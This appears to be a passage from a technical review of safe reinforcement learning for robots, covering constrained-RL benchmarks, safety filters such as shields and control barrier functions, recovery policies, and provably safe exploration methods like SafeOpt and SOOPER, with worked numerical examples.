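In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on a faster successor to Safety-Gymnasium. The benchmark has 24 settings (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty), and they trained each method for 500 million steps with ten repetitions. PPO-Lagrangian's final policy kept to a budget of 25 in 23 of the 24 settings. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward achieved this in only 12, which supports the case for a penalty that adjusts.

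However, PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward among the safe policies in only two settings. P3O, which increases a penalty while the policy is over budget, earned the most in eight but met the limit in only 17. FOCOPS, a relative of CPO, earned the most in six and met the limit in 20. Learning from camera images was much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from them, even at the easiest level.

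A Lagrangian method can also end up far over its cost limit. In the MetaDrive tests by Tetteh and Fleming, the final PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded a cost budget of 25 in 18 percent of episodes on the easiest setting and 39 percent on the hardest. A policy can exceed the budget in some episodes and still meet it on average, but on the hardest setting almost a third of episodes had a cost above 100, which is enough to put the average over 25.

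Some newer methods greatly reduce violations during training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports at least 100 times fewer failures throughout training than established methods, on a simulated pole-balancing cart and a two-legged walker. Its learner works out which actions still leave it a way to avoid a violation. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a method called JointSAC settled at a cost of almost zero per episode while an adversary disturbed the simulated robots. These results show that learners can avoid frequent violations in simulation, though neither method relies only on a cost limit and a penalty.

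Such figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *CAPSULE* (2026) finds that TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations on a hopping task, and earned more reward because it ignored the limits. But the counts come from ten separate test episodes after each update, not from the training episodes. Ray and colleagues had recommended counting everything that happens in training, since those are the events that would break a real robot. Wagner and colleagues do not study safety during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

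### What the benchmarks represent

Ray and colleagues based Safety Gym's dangers on practical problems in robotics but did not intend them as exact simulations. A dangerous area is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through, incurring a cost but no damage. A real robot that drives off a ledge can't continue, even if its total cost is still below the limit. In one CRAX task, a spider-like robot incurs a cost whenever a forbidden foot touches the ground, which tests whether it can follow a rule but has little to do with damage.

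The robots also receive unusually helpful information. By default, each of Safety Gym's distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so the learner gets separate readings for goals and hazards. On a real robot, recognising a hazard is often the hard part. The poor results from camera images in CRAX suggest that good scores with ideal sensors are weak evidence of how a robot that relies on cameras would perform.

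The budget of 25 is a convention, not a known level of acceptable harm. When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 15, methods on the easier tasks became much less safe without gaining much more reward. The convention also favours methods that limit average cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each violation as a threat to the robot's survival, so it had to convert the benchmark's budget $d$ to a limit of $d(1-\gamma)$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, but the two limits don't rule out the same behaviour.

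A low cost may mean only that the robot did very little. On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming found that none of their policies completed one stage of the route, and that those with lower costs had mostly travelled shorter distances. On the hardest MetaDrive setting, 28.6 percent of episodes with the CLIP-based method had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 percent for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from inactivity.

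Rankings can also change with chance and tuning. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error was about 40 percent of the average score with three repetitions, the number used in Safety Gym, and 22 percent with five. On one box-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three safe methods to about 81, from a range of 25 to 34, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

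The benchmarks differ most from real conditions in how much practice they allow. At 20 commands a second, the 500 million steps in CRAX would take a single robot 289 days of nonstop operation. The LEGO-sorting robot improved its policy in about 31,000 steps, roughly one sixteen-thousandth as many. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a method learns to respect a limit when mistakes do no damage and practice is almost unlimited, and neither condition holds for a robot learning on real hardware.

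## Can a separate safety layer stop a dangerous action?

A safety filter can block a dangerous action before the machine has tried it, which a limit on average safety violations usually can't do. However, the filter guards only against dangers that its designers described, and it works less well if a sensor or model is inaccurate. It can also leave a machine safe but unable to do its job.

In the common design, the learner proposes an action at each step and a separate filter predicts whether that action is safe. The machine then carries out either the proposed action or a safer substitute. The check doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it can work from the first step of training.

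Amodei and colleagues describe a simple example, an override that makes a helicopter climb when it flies too low. The height at which it should take over is hard to choose because it depends on how fast the helicopter is descending. A helicopter that descends at speed $v$ and can slow by at most $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. If $a$ is 4 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop from 4 m/s and 8 m to stop from 8 m/s, so an override set at 3 m prevents the slower crash but not the faster one. A better filter checks whether the machine could still recover after the proposed action.

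### Shields built from logical rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute this kind of check, a filter they call a shield, from rules written in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold at every step or after a given event.

In one example, a safety layer called a shield must keep a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could drain 3 litres before it can reopen, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The designers did not write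 the 93-litre and 4-litre limits into the rules.

The method finds such limits by treating control as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. For the tank, the game has 602 positions. A position is safe if the controller can keep obeying the rules forever, however the flow varies within the stated rates. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to another safe position and blocks the rest.

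This guarantee depends on the stated flow rates. If 3 litres a second could flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overfill the tank. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour outside the description of the environment used to calculate the shield. That description must divide the world into a finite number of situations, which is easier for a valve than for an arm with seven joints.

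### A correction learned from data

Dalal and colleagues avoid writing that description by learning part of it. Let $c(s)$ be a measurement that must stay below a limit $C$, such as a motor's temperature. A small neural network $g(s)$ estimates how strongly each part of the action $a$ affects the next reading:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

Because the estimate is a straight-line function of the action, one formula gives the smallest correction that keeps the predicted reading within the limit:

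$$a^*=a-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big)\,g(s).$$

Suppose a motor is at 58 °C, its limit is 60 °C, and a full-strength command of 1 would heat it by 4 °C. The predicted reading is 62 °C, so the formula cuts the command to 0.5.

Dalal and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside walls. With the correction, none of the ten training runs on each task broke a limit. Penalising the learner for going near the walls failed at all six distances they tried. The correction also sped up learning. On the spaceship tasks it was the only method that worked, because hitting a wall ended the episode before the ship could reach its target.

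The network first had to learn from 1,000 possibly unsafe episodes of random actions per task. The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time and that changing the action can avert danger within one or a few steps. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by starting corrections a short distance from the walls.

They also recorded data by repeating one random action throughout each episode. The network then predicted the readings more accurately than it did with data from constantly changing actions, but the filter worked less well. A low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a learned filter is safe.

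### Slowing an arm before it reaches a wall

Control barrier functions limit how fast a machine may approach danger. Designers choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a rate that the designers set. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all.

Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.2 m from a wall. If its distance from the wall is $d$ metres, then $h=d-0.2$. When the arm approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at that same speed, so $dh/dt=-v$. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the condition becomes

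$$v\le 2(d-0.2).$$

At 0.5 m the limit is 0.6 m/s, so the filter cuts an exploratory command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. At 0.3 m it cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, so it doesn't alter slower commands or movements parallel to the wall. An arm that always moves at the limit gets ever closer to the 0.2 m line without crossing it.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 0.1 m too far.

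| True distance | Limit with a correct reading | Limit with the faulty reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Stop | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.1 m | Back away at 0.2 m/s | Stop |

The faulty sensor lets the arm come within 0.1 m of the wall, which is half the intended margin. If the sensor read 0.3 m too far, the filter would let the arm hit the wall at 0.2 m/s. Designers can widen the margin by the largest error they expect, but then the arm can't work as close to the wall.

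The filter also has to check often enough. At 20 commands a second, an arm moving at the limit covers a tenth of the remaining gap with each command. If a command lasted longer than half a second, the arm could cross the whole gap before the next check.

Momentum causes a further problem, because the speed limit assumes that the arm can slow down instantly. An arm that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the filter first steps in at 0.5 m, the arm stops just as it reaches the wall. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore limit acceleration. For the arm and the wall, one setting of their formula gives

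$$a\le 4h-4v,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration towards the wall in m/s². An arm moving at 1 m/s then has to start braking 1.2 m from the wall, and it never needs to brake harder than about 0.74 m/s².

A filter needs a function $h$ for which the motors have at least one workable command in every state that $h$ classifies as safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding such a function as the main challenge and using it as the easier part.

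### Wrong models and missing rules

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on real robots running already trained policies. They started a Kinova arm in a different posture from the one used in training. The unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filter kept the arm within its limits.

A Unitree H1 humanoid was harder to protect. Its real mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could and added software to estimate unexplained forces. In runs of about a minute, the filter reduced violations of the robot's limits from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. In simulation, where the filter's model matched the robot, it reduced them from 3.14 per second to zero.

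Most of the improvement on the real robot came from eliminating excessive motor torque. Violations of the joint speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with another version of the filter they rose to 1.32. Model error matters here because, as Muraccioli and colleagues show, a joint's speed can exceed the limit by up to $\delta/\lambda$ if its real acceleration can differ from the predicted one by $\delta$. The parameter $\lambda$ plays the same role as the rate $\alpha$ in the wall example. A higher $\lambda$ reduces the excess but makes the robot brake later and harder.

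A robot can also come to harm even when the filter enforces every rule it has. In another simulation, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the humanoid to walk fast. Without the filter, every run ended because a joint exceeded its limit or parts of the robot collided, typically after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, neither happened, but every run ended in a fall after about 3 seconds. The filter had rules for joints, motors and collisions, but none for keeping the robot balanced.

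On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no command that satisfied all its rules. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two responses: damping the joints' motion, or going back to the learned policy with a limit only on motor torque. The filter's guarantee does not hold under either. Designers could rank the rules so that avoiding a collision takes priority over protecting a motor, but Muraccioli and colleagues leave that to future work.

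### Handing control to a recovery policy

Correcting one command at a time may not be enough for a robot that is losing its balance. A recovery policy is a fallback that takes over for as many steps as it needs to bring the machine back to safety.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns both the recovery policy and the rule for when to use it. A neural network estimates the risk $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, roughly the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to a violation later. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. Other designs hand over control when the learner's model of the world is too uncertain.

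The network needs examples of violations before training starts, and people can record these under supervision. On a physical da Vinci surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the method balanced successes against violations three times as efficiently as the next best alternative. The method reduces violations but doesn't rule them out, because the network estimates the risk from limited data.

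In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) start with a finished recovery policy and let it take over whenever the robot tilts or sinks too far from standing upright. They tested this only in simulation, on a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a four-legged walker (Ant) and a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The table compares average falls during training for SafeExplorer and plain PPO, which had no recovery policy.

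| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction counting the recovery policy's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer measure for a team that must train its own recovery policy on the same robot. The larger reductions are more relevant if the team can train that policy in a simulator or reuse it for many tasks. Even so, 830 falls would be a lot for a real robot.

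A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. The recovery policy for Ant succeeded in 70 to 91 percent of attempts, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the other two robots. On a fourth simulated robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it in training.

### When a filter gets in the way

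A filter that makes the smallest safe change to the policy's command can leave a robot stuck. If the target is directly behind a pillar, the policy commands the arm straight ahead, the filter reduces its forward speed to zero, and nothing moves it sideways. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) describe these false resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away. In simulated obstacle tests, they removed some of the resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together, but their method covers only systems with linear equations of motion.

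A correction can also push a policy into situations it never learned to handle. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* on a real Franka arm with two pretrained vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path.

Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every attempt, though π0.5 still closed the drawer in 45 percent of its attempts at that task. With a barrier filter, the arm never hit the obstacle, but π0.5 completed only 5 percent of its attempts at each task and GR00T N1.5 completed 40 percent. The filter pushed the arm off the path that people had demonstrated, and from there the policy often gave poor commands.

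Huang and colleagues then changed the demonstrations without adding more. When people demonstrated each task along curved and offset paths, with no obstacle, the two models succeeded safely in 65 to 75 percent of attempts. When people demonstrated several ways around a blocking obstacle, the figure rose to between 75 and 90 percent. They call this approach InteR-VLA.

These tests are good evidence that the filter worked for the hazard it covered. Across the two tasks, the arm made 240 filtered attempts without a collision, which makes a collision rate above about 1.2 percent unlikely under the same conditions. But the filter modeled the gripper as an ellipsoid and measured its distance from an obstacle that a vision model had identified, so it would not have prevented the accident described earlier, in which a Franka arm's elbow hit a camera.

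### Learning behind a filter

The models in Huang and colleagues' tests learned by imitation and didn't practise with the filter on. A reinforcement learner that practises with the filter on can collect data from the states the filter pushes it into and adapt to them. But it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the filter always corrects them.

When the filter replaces an action, the reward recorded for the blocked proposal affects whether the learner keeps proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the blocked proposal or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. The second option gives the learner no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the researchers' shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

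Thananjeyan and colleagues also attribute the outcome to the action the learner proposed, even when the recovery policy acts instead. They argue that if the system recorded only the recovery policy's action, the learner would never connect its proposal with the outcome and might keep repeating it. Daneshmand and colleagues accept this method for algorithms that learn from stored experience, but show that it biases algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose every action. To avoid this bias, SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the calculation, and it has the learner imitate recovery actions only when they succeed.

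This choice can matter more than having a recovery policy at all. When Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO, the simulated Ant fell about 52,000 times, compared with 37,600 without a recovery policy. This result applies to their adaptation, not to the original algorithm, which learns from stored experience.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how much a learner comes to depend on its filter. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles with a barrier filter, a penalty for proposing actions the filter would correct, both, or neither. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 new layouts.

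| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. Adding the penalty during training largely solved this problem. The penalty alone did almost as well as the two together, and the 0.8-point gap could be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when Yang and colleagues disturbed the robot's movements, succeeding 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not.

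They then used the combined method to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in a simulator and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles when operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. These results show that a policy can retain safer behavior from simulated training, but because the filter ran only in the simulator, they don't show that it can protect a humanoid exploring on hardware.

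Yang and colleagues prefer to leave the filter off on a humanoid because its sensors are noisy and its computing power is limited. Huang and colleagues' results favour keeping it on. Without the filter, their π0.5 policies trained on varied demonstrations of the sponge task avoided collisions in 65 to 80 percent of attempts with familiar obstacles, but in only 35 to 50 percent with unfamiliar ones. With the filter on, no attempt ended in a collision. Even the 92.7 percent success rate in Yang and colleagues' simulation would be too low to justify removing the filter from a robot working near people.

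## Can a learner establish that an action is safe before trying it?

A learner can establish that an action is safe before trying it, but only with knowledge that its own safe trials cannot supply. Suppose two machines respond identically to every command except one. That command is harmless on machine A but destroys machine B. Until the learner sends it, both machines produce the same data, no matter how many other commands it tries, so the learner behaves the same way on both. If it has a 30 percent chance of trying the command on A, it has a 30 percent chance of destroying B. A learner that is certain never to destroy B can therefore never use the command on A, even if it is the best command there.

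The learner therefore needs something other than data to rule out machine B. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call safe learning without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task", and Vignola and colleagues call it "generally ill-posed". Methods with a safety proof usually require knowing one safe behaviour and a limit on how differently the machine can respond to similar actions.

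### Working outwards from a safe action

The simplest such limit is a limit on slope. Suppose a mobile robot has to stop before a wall, and let $f(x)$ be the distance left, in metres, when it brakes from speed $x$. An engineer may know that each extra metre per second uses up at most $L$ metres of that distance:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,|x-x'|.$$

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. Let $L=2$, and suppose the robot stops 0.8 m short of the wall from 0.5 m/s. It then can't hit the wall at any speed up to $0.5+0.8/2=0.9$ m/s, so it can safely try 0.9 m/s and repeat the calculation. If the distance really falls by 1 m for each extra metre per second, the trials go like this:

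| Speed tried | Distance left | Highest speed now safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.1 m/s |
| 1.1 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.1 m | 1.25 m/s |

The robot gets ever closer to 1.3 m/s, the speed at which it would touch the wall, without reaching it. If it can learn each distance only to within 0.1 m, it has to subtract that error every time, and its speed levels off at 1.2 m/s.

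The robot's safety depends on $L$ not being set too low. If the distance actually fell by 3 m for each extra metre per second, the robot would still conclude that 0.9 m/s was safe, and it would hit the wall. Setting $L$ too high keeps the robot safe but slows its exploration. With $L=8$, the first trial would show only that speeds up to 0.6 m/s are safe.

Some safe actions stay out of reach even when $L$ is right. Suppose a motor runs smoothly at 500 and 1,500 revolutions per minute but shakes itself apart at 1,000. A learner that starts at 500 can extend its safe range only up to the edge of the dangerous band, and nothing it measures there shows that 1,500 is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore aim for the best setting that a learner can reach through a chain of settings, each proved safe before the learner tries it, rather than the best setting overall.

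### SafeOpt and its confidence bounds

Their algorithm, SafeOpt, combines a slope limit with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives, for every setting, a predicted value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The engineer chooses a formula, the kernel, for how strongly the values at two settings go together. Suppose that, before any data, the model predicts a safety margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. After one exact measurement $y$, the prediction for another setting with correlation $\rho$ to the measured one is

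$$\mu=\rho y,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the measured margin is 0.8, the model predicts a margin of 0.79 with an uncertainty of 0.14 for a close neighbour with $\rho=0.99$. For a more distant setting with $\rho=0.9$, it predicts 0.72 with an uncertainty of 0.44. The predictions are similar, but the second is about three times as uncertain.

SafeOpt judges a setting by a pessimistic estimate of its safety margin, the lower bound $\mu-k\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the predicted margin, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $k$ is a chosen multiplier. With a safety threshold of zero and $k=3$, a setting with a predicted margin of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 has a lower bound of $0.8-0.6=0.2$, so the learner may try it. A setting with a predicted margin of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 fails because its lower bound is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$. If the prediction stays at 0.5, the setting passes once its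 uncertainty falls below about 0.17, but the learner can reduce that uncertainty only by measuring neighbouring settings that have already passed.

This example checks each setting's own lower bound, a more aggressive variant that Sui and colleagues offer. The original SafeOpt takes the lower bound at a setting already in the safe set and subtracts $L$ times the distance to the new setting, as the braking robot did.

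The safe set grows only if the learner tests settings within it whose results could prove others safe. In each round, SafeOpt identifies these settings, along with those that might be the best in the set, and tries whichever has the most uncertain outcome. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that chose the safe setting with the highest optimistic estimate of its score. On some artificial problems, the simpler rule got stuck because better settings lay beyond low-scoring ones at the edge of the safe set, which it never tested.

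On 100 artificial functions that matched its assumptions, SafeOpt very rarely tried an unsafe setting, while an ordinary optimistic method did so regularly. Sui and colleagues also tested it on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes could be painful. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) reports that other researchers later used the approach to tune a quadrotor's controller, but that the tuned controller served only one task and the quadrotor needed a reset between trials. SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate experiment with a few adjustable numbers and doesn't model how one action changes the situation for the next.

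### How many standard deviations are enough?

SafeOpt comes with a theorem. If its assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every setting it tries is safe, and after a finite number of trials it finds a setting close to the best reachable one. But the theorem doesn't allow a multiplier of 3. It uses

$$k=\sqrt{\beta_t},\qquad \beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $t$ is the number of the trial, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ observations can reveal about the function, and $B$ limits the function's complexity. On the tenth trial, with $\delta=0.05$ and a modest $\gamma_t$ of 1, the multiplier is at least 211. A setting with a predicted margin of 0.8 would pass only if its uncertainty were below 0.004.

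Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that no implementation they knew of runs the algorithm that way. All use a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant such as 2, which cancels the guarantee. The three standard deviations in the example above are no better justified. In the paper's simulations, the true function sometimes fell well outside the bounds set by such constants, even on fairly easy problems.

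Newer formulas give much smaller multipliers, often not far above the rules of thumb. They have the form $k=B+(\text{a term for noise and data})$, and the difficulty is now in choosing $B$, an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm grows with the function's size and with its irregularity relative to the kernel. If the true norm is 5 and an engineer enters 1, the multiplier is 4 too small. With a multiplier of 7 instead of 3, the setting with a margin of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 would have had a lower bound of $-0.6$.

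Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that the usual kinds of engineering knowledge don't give a value for $B$. Too low a value caused safety violations in their simulations, and very cautious bounds can stop exploration. They propose LoSBO, whose safety depends only on a slope limit and a maximum measurement error, as in the braking example. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try, but an error in the Gaussian process no longer makes a trial unsafe.

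The argument for LoSBO is that control engineers already work with slope limits and can sometimes derive them from physics or a detailed simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes estimating an upper bound on the norm from data. For a braking robot, LoSBO seems the better choice, because the robot's mass and braking force limit the slope. For a performance score that combines speed, accuracy and energy use, it is much less clear where a slope limit would come from.

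### Exploring where the machine can recover

A robot's actions change its situation, so a safe action must also leave the robot with a safe next step. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it always brings the machine back to that goal state.

They find such a region with a Lyapunov function $v$, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers $v$ from anywhere below height $c$, a machine that starts below $c$ stays below it and ends up at the goal. The learner doesn't know exactly where a step will lead, so it uses the worst plausible height of the next state,

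$$u_n(x,a)=v(\mu_n(x,a))+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a),$$

where $\mu_n$ is the predicted next state from state $x$ under action $a$, $\sigma_n$ is the uncertainty, and $L_v$ limits the slope of $v$.

Suppose the machine is at height 1.0 and its policy's next action is predicted to take it to 0.7, with an uncertainty term of 0.2. Even in the worst plausible case it reaches 0.9, so it moves downhill. If this holds at every point below 1.5, those points form a safe region.

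An exploratory action may go uphill as long as it ends inside the region, because the policy can bring the machine back from there. An action that raises the height from 1.0 to a predicted 1.2, with the same uncertainty of 0.2, reaches 1.4 at worst, so the learner may try it. The learner may not try an action that might reach 1.6. Each trial improves the model, which lets the learner improve the policy and often prove a larger region safe.

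Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from a large tilt. The learner started with a model that underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the learner had a better policy and a larger safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen. As in SafeOpt, they replaced the multiplier from the theorem with a constant of 2.

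The method is hard to scale because it checks the downhill condition at every point of a grid. With 100 divisions per dimension, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 points, while the seven angles and seven speeds of a seven-jointed arm give $10^{28}$ points. The definition of safety is also narrow, because a state can lie well inside the region of attraction while the arm passes through the space where someone is standing.

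### SOOPER's fallback policy

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, avoids the grid by checking only the action that the machine is about to take. It needs a fallback policy that already meets the safety budget, usually one that developers trained cautiously in a simulator or on recorded data. The fallback may be slow or earn little reward.

SOOPER also learns a model of the machine, in practice a set of neural networks that each predict what an action will do. Where the networks disagree, the model is uncertain. From this model SOOPER calculates a pessimistic cost for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the fallback policy $\hat\pi$ from then on:

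$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the sum is the predicted cost, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each unit of uncertainty. At every step, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode. If the total is below the budget $d$, SOOPER executes the learner's action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

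The following example has a budget of 5 and ignores discounting. A small car is learning to drive around some tyres.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Surcharge for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the tyres | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 | Learner |
| Pass close to a tyre | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | Fallback |
| The same pass, many episodes later | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.7 | Learner |

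The switch in the second row stays within the budget because of the check in the first. Before the car drove towards the tyres, SOOPER had calculated that this action followed by the fallback policy would incur a cost of at most 4.4 on average. When the learner then proposes something too risky, the car switches to the fallback policy, completing the plan that already passed the check. At the start of an episode there is no earlier check, so the fallback policy has to meet the budget by itself. In the proof, once the fallback policy takes over, it stays in control until the end of the episode.

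The third row shows how the learner becomes free to try more actions. The model now predicts the outcome of the pass with less uncertainty, though the pass is no less dangerous than before.

### Practising in the learned model

A learner that kept triggering the fallback would improve slowly, so SOOPER trains the learner's policy inside the learned model, where a collision damages nothing. Whenever a simulated action would trigger the fallback, the episode ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned from there. If that estimate is 4 and a route within the budget earns 7, the learner does better by finding the route. This training needs no separate penalty for cost, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can do it.

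The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, it might keep using the best policy it can already prove safe instead of gathering the data that would allow a better one. The switching rule still limits what the learner may do on the real machine.

In an experiment without the early endings, the learner got no signal that it had triggered the fallback and kept incurring high costs. With them, it relied on the fallback less and less. The fallback also helped the learner explore. On a simulated task with a small target, Wendl and colleagues replaced the fallback with a rule that only braked. The robot stayed within its budget but learned more slowly, and when the learner's own policy started untrained, it didn't master the task within 200 episodes.

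### The two theorems

Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode.

Their other theorem concerns reward. Add up, over $N$ episodes, how much less reward the learner expects to earn than the best safe policy would. This total, the cumulative regret, satisfies

$$R(N)\le \mathcal O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

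where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can still reveal about the machine. If $\Gamma$ were constant, four times as many episodes would double the total shortfall and halve the average per episode. In reality $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, so the average shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows slowly.

ActSafe, the 2025 method from As and colleagues, has a weaker guarantee of this kind. It first explores without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies it can prove safe, and then looks for the best of them. It guarantees safety throughout and a good policy at the end, but the machine may do its job badly until then, which matters for a robot that is supposed to work while it learns.

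The surcharge $\lambda$ shows how far the proof is from a usable setting. In the theorem it equals

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the largest possible cost of one step, $m$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the confidence multiplier and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $m=4$, $\beta=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the surcharge is 8,910 per unit. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 8.9 to the estimate in a single step and exceed the budget of 5. The fallback would drive nearly all the time. In their experiments Wendl and colleagues varied the surcharge. On a simulated pole-balancing cart, higher values made it more reliable at staying within the budget, and lower ones earned more reward.

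### Comparisons and the race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. SAILR also uses a backup policy and ends a training episode when that policy takes over. CRPO and a primal-dual method, which penalizes unsafe behavior with a weight that changes during training, solve constrained problems but don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same cautious policy, which had been trained under slightly wrong physics, and continued training under the correct physics.

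SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. On tasks where another method also did so, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, a disturbance that the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers checked the budget against averages over batches of 128 attempts, so single attempts could still exceed it.

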